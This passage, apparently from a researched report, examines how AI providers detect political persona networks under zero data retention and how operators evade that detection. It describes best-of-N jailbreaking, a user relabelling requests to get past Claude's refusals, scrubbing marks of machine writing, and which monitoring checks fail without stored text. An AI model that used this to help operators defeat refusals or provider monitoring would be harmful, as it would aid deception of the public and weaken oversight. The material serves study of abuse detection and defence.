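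Neither company discloses in its retention documents what share of its traffic is under zero retention. Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but a count of bans can't show how many operators worked where the company kept no history. A provider also can't quote prompts it never stored, so the cases published in threat reports probably underrepresent operators who work through customers with zero retention.

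Such operators don't need to get the approval themselves. The Bet Bot gambling network reached OpenAI's models through a startup, and if a startup had zero retention, its privacy terms would also cover everyone who used its product.

### Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Large cloud companies resell access to models, so the company that handles the stored data may not be the one that made the model. For Claude, which company handles the data depends on the product the customer chooses.

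| How the customer reaches Claude | Who handles the data |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon |
| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic |

An operator with one account each on Anthropic's API, Bedrock and the Google-managed service would leave records with three companies. Each company would have a third of the comments, and a search for shared templates at Anthropic would miss the other two accounts. A similar problem arises with OpenAI's models on Azure OpenAI, where Microsoft runs its own classifiers and reviews.

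Cooperation can fill part of the gap. Anthropic said in *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) that it was working closely with Amazon and Google to detect election-related harms on their clouds, but it gave no cases or numbers.

### The change for the most capable models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for what it calls Covered Models, on every platform that offers them. The first were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and by November Anthropic's *Covered Models* also listed versions 5.1 and 5.2 of each. The change affected only customers with zero retention, because Anthropic already stored everyone else's text.

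Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example it gives is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards; it also mentions espionage and data extortion. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

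Anthropic predicted in one of its risk reports that its data retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

The 30-day retention rule does little to expose persona networks. An operator doesn't need the most capable model to write a ten-word comment, and customers with zero retention can keep that arrangement by using any other Claude model. Amazon holds the stored data for Bedrock customers, and Google holds it for customers of its Agent Platform, so the text is in one place for 30 days but not necessarily at Anthropic.

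### Which detections still work

Under zero retention, a provider can still check each request as it arrives. That check can cover the whole conversation, because software that uses an API normally resends it with each request. If an operator pastes in a record of each persona's politics, or a "master doctrine file" like the one in the case Anthropic linked to UAE officials, the check can cover that too.

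A provider that has found the "electrcity" template in an ordinary account can also compare every new request with that template, including requests from customers with zero retention. It can't discover a new template by comparing those customers' past requests, because it no longer has them.

| Detection | With zero retention | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and live classifiers | Works | They read the current request |
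| Search for a known template | Works | The provider stores the template, and needs no customer history |
| Links through payment or sign-up details | Works | These are account records |
| Watermark in a public post | Works | The test needs only the key, but doesn't identify the customer |
| Review of an account's past month | Fails | The requests are gone |
| Search for an unknown shared template | Fails | There is nothing to compare |
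| Matching a post with an earlier output | Fails | The output is gone |

If an investigator gives the provider a planted code, such as a made-up reference number, before sending it to the invented nurse, the provider can watch for it in new requests. If the investigator has already sent it, the provider can't go back and search yesterday's requests for it.

The failures affect persona networks more than many other kinds of misuse because the sign of a network can be repetition over time. The toll operator's comments, for example, become suspicious only when the same request arrives every weekday.

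### Keeping something less than the text

A provider can try to recover some of the missed detections by storing a record derived from the text, the simplest being classifier scores. Under zero retention, Anthropic still keeps its safety classifiers' results to enforce its rules, so it can count how often an account triggers them.

A provider that keeps only scores can combine signals, but it can't check whether the flagged accounts belong to persona networks. In the earlier example of one million accounts, two detectors together flagged 72 accounts that did and about 100 that didn't. If the provider has the text, its staff can read what each flagged account wrote. Otherwise, it must ban all the accounts, ignore them all or ask the customers to explain their activity. The scores also reveal something about the customer, since a long run of flags for political deception suggests that the account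 writes about politics.

#### Hashes

A provider could store hashes of requests to find exact repeats without keeping the words. It would need to remove the slots before hashing, or use MinHash, to recognise the toll template when the topic changes. A MinHash list of 100 numbers estimates the similarity of two templates with a typical error of about 0.05.

The list can leak a short text to anyone who has the hash functions and can guess phrases. The toll template contains 12 three-word sequences, and each of the 100 numbers comes from one of them. The chance that a particular sequence supplied none of the numbers is (11/12)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 6,000. Someone who guesses "blame the toll" can therefore confirm it almost every time. For a contract with 5,000 different sequences, a correct guess would match a number in the list only about 2% of the time. MinHash thus protects a long business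 document better than a short political comment. A secret key would stop a thief from testing guesses, but the provider could still test them.

Anthropic keeps some derived records for technical reasons, even from customers with zero retention. One optional feature briefly stores a fingerprint of hashes and estimated token counts to compare a request with the next one. Another, which makes Claude answer in a fixed JSON structure, stores that structure for up to 24 hours after its last use. Anthropic doesn't describe using these records to detect misuse. LKM Company, the French agency, required such a structure for every article, so if it had used this feature daily, its template would have stayed in storage even under zero retention. OpenAI classes such structures as "system data", along with billing information and usage statistics, and not as customer content.

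#### Embeddings and summaries

Stored embeddings would let a provider find reworded templates, translations and posts that resemble an earlier output. For short texts, they are also the riskiest substitute for storing the text itself. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Cornell University trained a model to reconstruct texts from their embeddings. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts word for word, and also recovered people's full names from clinical notes. A 15-word social media reply is only about 20 tokens long, so storing its embedding may protect it little better than storing the reply. The attack requires access to the model that made the embeddings, which the provider has but a thief might not.

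A model could instead summarise each conversation as soon as it ends, and the provider could then delete the text. Software such as Clio could group the summaries without anyone reading the conversations. A summary such as "the user wants 20 complaints about a toll from different residents" preserves most of what an investigator needs. But summaries can reveal an honest campaign's plans just as clearly, as in "the user is drafting an attack on the finance minister for Friday".

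#### Short windows

A provider might store the full text for only a few days. The right retention period depends on how often an operator repeats a request. If an operator sends the same instruction every weekday morning, a one-day window contains one copy, a week contains five, and 30 days contain about 21. A monthly report to a client would appear once in 30 days. That one copy is enough to expose the operation if a classifier recognises it, but not to show that the report recurs.

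Retention windows also limit what a provider can do with an outside tip. In Bogus Bylines, the articles by invented journalists appeared over about 15 months, so a provider that kept text for 30 days would have had the requests behind only the latest ones. Anthropic writes that detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time", but doesn't explain why it chose 30 days.

### Storing the text with the customer

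Both companies now offer a way to monitor stored text that the customer holds. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its existing checks for customers with zero retention judge each interaction separately. It previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look across related interactions while the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the text on its own servers, encrypted with the customer's keys.

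When the system finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI sees only a category and a severity. The customer can share the text, for example to appeal a ban. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's approach, but Anthropic soon announced something similar.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores activity data in the customer's own cloud account. Automated checks scan a rolling window of this data and send any flags to the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic's employees. The company planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn of 2026. Until then, it offered some customers zero retention with the Fable models, though it could withdraw the offer in response to misuse.

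These systems could detect an employee who misuses a bank's account to run fake personas. They are less suited to cases where the customer itself runs the personas. If LKM Company had received the alerts about its own invented news sites, it would have learned which requests to change. OpenAI would at least know the alert's category and severity, but Anthropic's announcement does not explain what Anthropic would learn.

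The two announcements also don't explain whether the checks can compare data from different customers. A system that looked only within each customer's storage could find the template shared by the seven "electrcity" accounts if their operator had opened them all under one business contract, but not if the operator had signed a separate contract for each.

It is also unclear whether the checks look for influence operations. Anthropic names cyber and biological weapons work and signs of stolen credentials, but its wording allows for other threats. OpenAI mentions people who coordinate across accounts but does not say what they might be coordinating.

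### What customers have to check themselves

OpenAI makes customers with zero retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies and for meeting any legal duties to moderate or report content. Customers who choose Private Safety Processing must also set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers using Anthropic's equivalent have to staff the alert queue.

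A firm that sells a reply assistant may be better placed than the model provider to detect sockpuppet networks, because it knows which user sent each request. It can also require users to connect the social media accounts they post from. But checking costs money and may lose the firm a paying user, and model providers' published terms don't describe any test of how well these firms check.

Anthropic's API has an optional feature for customer profiles, which can hold information about a business's end users without any prompts or outputs. Anthropic keeps each profile until the business deletes it. If a reply-assistant firm attached profiles to its requests, the provider might be able to count flags for each user even when it stored no text, although a dishonest firm could invent the profiles.

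### The dispute over stored conversations

The strongest technical argument for storing conversations, which both companies accept, is that some misuse can't be seen in a single interaction. Stored text also helps a provider correct its mistakes, because a reviewer who reads the conversations may find that a suspected network's requests came from a novelist or a hotel.

Businesses object to data retention because of confidentiality rules and contracts. Anthropic's customers told it that their rules restrict who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Adding a company that stores such data can require them to notify every client and change contracts.

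The danger for political users is that stored text may later be used in ways nobody intended. A Chinese dissident abroad might use a chatbot to translate testimony about the police. The official who described his harassment campaigns to ChatGPT would have found the dissident's conversation valuable, and a thief or a government could try to obtain it. Providers can also change their rules, as Anthropic did on campaign writing.

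Courts can also override a promise to delete. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. The order covered most ChatGPT users and ordinary API customers, none of whom were accused of anything, but it did not cover customers with zero retention. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

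Companies that can negotiate a contract get the strictest privacy terms. A dissident or a tenants' association with two volunteers probably uses a consumer app, which doesn't offer zero retention. Many of the operators described in the threat reports also used consumer accounts.

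## How operators avoid detection of their requests

Providers often keep text from consumer accounts for weeks, and some operators try to make that text less revealing. Published reports describe four kinds of evasion, all by operators who were still caught.

| What the operator does | Signals it weakens | Signals that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the purpose of a request | Refusals, classifiers that read one request | Repetition, reused templates, earlier refused requests |
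| Spreads work over accounts or companies | Volume per account, review of one account's history | Shared templates and formats, payment records, familiar brands |
| Removes marks of machine writing | Readers' suspicions, text-only detectors, exact matches | The provider's copy of the text, near matches |
| Moves to an open-weight model | Everything the provider would have recorded from then on | Platform data, older records, any work still done on hosted models |

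### Hiding the purpose

The Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic (Anthropic's case GTG-04001) got around Claude's objections at least twice, once by giving the political weighting in staff scores a neutral label. The user also wanted to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the user switched to a version based on anonymous sources. Anthropic does not say whether the new version still named anyone, so it is unclear whether the refusal protected those people.

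A new label can get past a classifier that reads only the latest request. But the scores still favoured the same politics, and a reviewer could discover this by comparing them with the articles. A provider can also look for a refused request followed by a milder version of it. This is weak evidence by itself, because honest users reword requests too. A historian whose question about a massacre is refused will probably try again with more explanation.

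The user in Bangui also hid the purpose inconsistently. Anthropic infers from the reused templates and standing instructions that most of the planning took place before the user sent Claude anything. That kept the planning out of Anthropic's records, but the user still told Claude to put pro-Russian and anti-French talking points in the stories. In the Russian state-media case, a user made no attempt at disguise and told Claude to drop its warnings that claims were unverified.

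### Spreading the work

Using many accounts keeps the volume on each one low, although the man in Bangladesh with 29 accounts requested the same fixed batches throughout. Outsiders often can't tell how many accounts an operator has used. CNA notes, for example, that OpenAI did not disclose the number for the Russian and Iranian operations of October 2026.

Operators can also split their work between different companies' AI models. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that OpenAI began investigating after reading a threat report by Meta. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the operation returned. Its users had ChatGPT turn Russian texts into French video scripts and sometimes write prompts for another company's video model. Some of the videos had an AI-generated newsreader, but OpenAI could not confirm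 which service had made the newsreader or the other footage.

The scripts and video prompts were still in ChatGPT, however, and OpenAI found a TikTok video whose images matched the prompts. The operators had also kept the names of the fake news outlets that OpenAI exposed in 2024. New names would have hidden the connection better but meant giving up the outlets' followers, though the main X account had only 172.

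In the case OpenAI calls "No Bell", a user who was probably in Russia wrote articles and social media posts about African politics. OpenAI's investigation began with a lead from Meta. The user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Gemini, Google's model, and once to alter a picture that Gemini had apparently made. The picture became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya. Google may therefore have had a record of the original picture, while OpenAI had the articles and Meta had the page.

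Neither case shows that the operators used several companies to avoid detection. They may only have wanted pictures and video. The man in Bangladesh, for example, wanted images, which Claude doesn't generate, so he had it write image prompts. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding malicious users who used several models. Many honest video makers also use several, so a prompt written for another company's model is not suspicious by itself.

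### Removing the marks of a machine

Many readers treat frequent em-dashes as a sign of machine writing. The No Bell user sometimes asked for text without them and wanted articles that read like a human journalist's. In one article on a Ghanaian news site, someone had removed the em-dashes from ChatGPT's version without repairing the sentences, which left the text garbled. In GTG-04001, the user also had Claude drop formatting habits that might reveal that it wrote the text.

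These changes may fool readers and can defeat a search for identical text, but they are much less effective against a provider that compares a published article with its own records. If an operator removes five em dashes from a 600-word article and accidentally joins the words on either side of each one, the two versions still have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.94, based on three-word sequences.

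The provider also sees any request to make text sound more human, but honest students make that request too.

In No Bell, removing em-dashes from the articles did not hide better evidence, which came from their supposed author. Many of the articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, which OpenAI found on 53 of them. He supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research database. His photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

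Other operators leave the marks in. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that kept the em-dashes in its posts, which criticised Vietnam's environmental record, President Marcos of the Philippines and Hong Kong's democracy activists. The name is a pun on the nine-dash line, the boundary China uses to claim most of the South China Sea.

Cleaner text would probably not have kept the network hidden. Its accounts reused hashtags, images and videos from earlier Chinese operations, and many had stock photographs or default usernames. The news site Philstar found part of the network on X without OpenAI's help.

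### Moving to models that nobody monitors

If a provider bans an operator, the operator can download an open-weight model and continue. Some people therefore argue that detection by providers only displaces persona networks, because the same comments still appear but the provider can no longer see who requests them.

There is some evidence that operators are moving to open-weight models. According to the Chinese official's reports on "cyber special operations", teams in one province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this, though it had previously exposed users from China who wanted open-weight models for monitoring social media and writing phishing emails. Olejnik's experiment also suggests that small local models can keep a persona's politics consistent.

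*AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), an article relaying a New York Times report, says that Iran and China have used open-source AI systems to automate fake accounts and their posts. This may or may not be displacement away from monitored models, because "open-source" could describe the model or only the agent program. An open-source agent program can run on the operator's computer while sending every request to a hosted model, whose provider could still monitor the work.

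The Nine-emdash Line network on X kept running after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI does not say who or what wrote the later posts. The operators might have switched to a local model or another hosted one, written the posts by hand, or used text they already had.

Where reports show what operators did after a ban, some used a monitored service again, even though they had reason to know that a provider might be watching them. Stop News returned to ChatGPT. The Kenyan user had apparently returned to OpenAI after a ban and was also working with Claude.

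Operators also kept choosing hosted American models in 2026, although they could have downloaded alternatives. The users behind the two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI reported in June used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, as did the Russians who promoted the Burke Institute in August. OpenAI exposed two more operations on ChatGPT in October.

OpenAI found it ironic that the Chinese users criticised American AI with an American model, but wrote that it was "not in a position to determine what drove this choice". Their reason matters for the displacement argument, because if they chose ChatGPT for its better English, they may leave once an open-weight model writes English well enough. If they were used to ChatGPT or didn't expect to be caught, a ban might drive them away.

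These cases can't show how commonly operators move to local models, because OpenAI sees only the operators who stay. They do show that some operators stay even though a free alternative exists.

Some operators may also move only part of their work off a provider's service. The Chinese official reportedly worked with teams that used local models but still used ChatGPT for the status reports. A provider might then no longer see the posts but still have a description of the operation behind them.

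Even an operator who eventually switches to a local model may first lose accounts or have the wider operation exposed. Meta removed No Bell's Facebook pages, which the user could not have replaced by downloading a model. The Burke Institute investigation began with generated social media posts and led to a much larger website of copied articles. OpenAI concluded that a minor use of AI can expose the wider operation. Investigators lose that opportunity if the operator uses a local model from the start.

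Operators may also learn what to avoid from published cases. OpenAI quotes VIGINUM, a French agency that tracks foreign interference online, as saying that Stop News's use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" since OpenAI and Meta published their reports. OpenAI also saw fewer image requests. The timing suggests that the operators reacted to the exposure, but they were also turning to video and may have needed fewer pictures.

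### What evasion costs

The toll operator's 20 accounts need 400 replies a day. If someone spends one minute editing each reply so it looks less machine-written, this takes six hours and 40 minutes, most of the working day that the model was supposed to save. The operator could have a second model do the editing, but if that model is also hosted, another provider now has a copy of the replies.

Every extra tool can also introduce mistakes. A caption in one Stop News video used the French word *ces* ("these") where *ses* ("his" or "its") was correct. The two words sound alike, and ChatGPT's translation had the right one. OpenAI concluded that somebody had transcribed the caption from the audio, and that nobody who knew French had checked it.

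Operators also make mistakes when they write without the model's help. One of the Telegram channels connected to the Burke Institute's promoters posed as an American outlet, but its description promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". OpenAI reports that a user generated the channel's profile picture with ChatGPT, but doesn't say who wrote the description. A language model would probably have produced better English, but the provider would have had a record of the text.

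Operators who want to attract less attention have to post less. Cyber Security News reports that Two Six Technologies, an American contractor, studied suspected Russian and Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. Both countries' operators halved their number of posts, improved the quality, and reused old accounts instead of creating new ones. The number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. If the operators still used a hosted model to write the posts, its provider would have had about half as many requests to compare.

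Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* attributes the change partly to operators wanting to avoid the platforms' bot detection. But the company identified the accounts with its own machine-learning models, so its figures may miss posts from accounts whose operators had made them look genuine. The company also sells this kind of analysis, and its result is hard to check because it provides the full report only on request.

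Operators can also spend months building a convincing persona before they post about politics. Republic World's *China Using AI-Generated Social Media Personas To Influence Taiwan Elections* summarises a New York Times report on research by Vanderbilt University and Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese non-profit. Some accounts posted AI-generated images on Instagram for months, then gradually introduced politics on Threads as Taiwan's local elections approached. Others mixed posts about food, animals and celebrities with messages supporting unification with China.

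A provider that saw only the requests for animal pictures would have little reason to investigate. The researchers worked from the posts, using a tool that compares language patterns, tone and word choice. Some accounts combined AI-generated images with human writing, so no provider would have received their text. Some also posted during regular business hours, which suggested that employees were running them. Republic World gives no error rates for the tool.

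Planning how to avoid detection can expose an operation. The users behind Data Center Bandwagon had ChatGPT edit reports on how to keep Facebook from noticing that their accounts worked together. The reports discussed backup accounts and keeping the accounts' activity separate. Those precautions might have worked against Facebook, but OpenAI could see from the reports that the accounts had a common operator.

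### Operations that nobody found

The costs above come from operators who got caught, so nobody knows whether evasion usually fails or whether the reports contain only the failures.

Biologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have missed, and a provider could try it on operators. Suppose the provider's own detectors find *n*₁ operators, outside tips point to *n*₂, and *m* operators appear on both lists. If the two methods work independently and every operator is equally easy to find, the total is roughly

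N = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

If a provider finds 30 operators through detectors and 20 through tips, with 10 of them found both ways, the estimated total is 60. The provider has found 40 different operators, so it would conclude that about 20 remain undetected.

But an operator who hides well from a provider may also hide well from journalists and platforms. If there were another 100 operators whom neither method could find, the three counts would not change and the estimate would still be 60, although the true number would be 160. The estimate is therefore too low when the most careful operators avoid both kinds of detection.

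Companies do not publish the counts needed even for this flawed estimate. Anthropic described nine influence operations in September 2026. It found seven through its own detections or investigations and two through outside tips, but does not say whether its own systems had also flagged either of those two.

An operation can mislead a provider even after the provider has found it. In 2024, OpenAI put Stop News in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, largely because British websites appeared to have formed partnerships with it. VIGINUM and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two a year after its first report.

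A fall in detections is hard to interpret. If a provider catches ten persona networks one month and two the next, the other eight may have given up, moved to a local model, or stayed and learned to hide.
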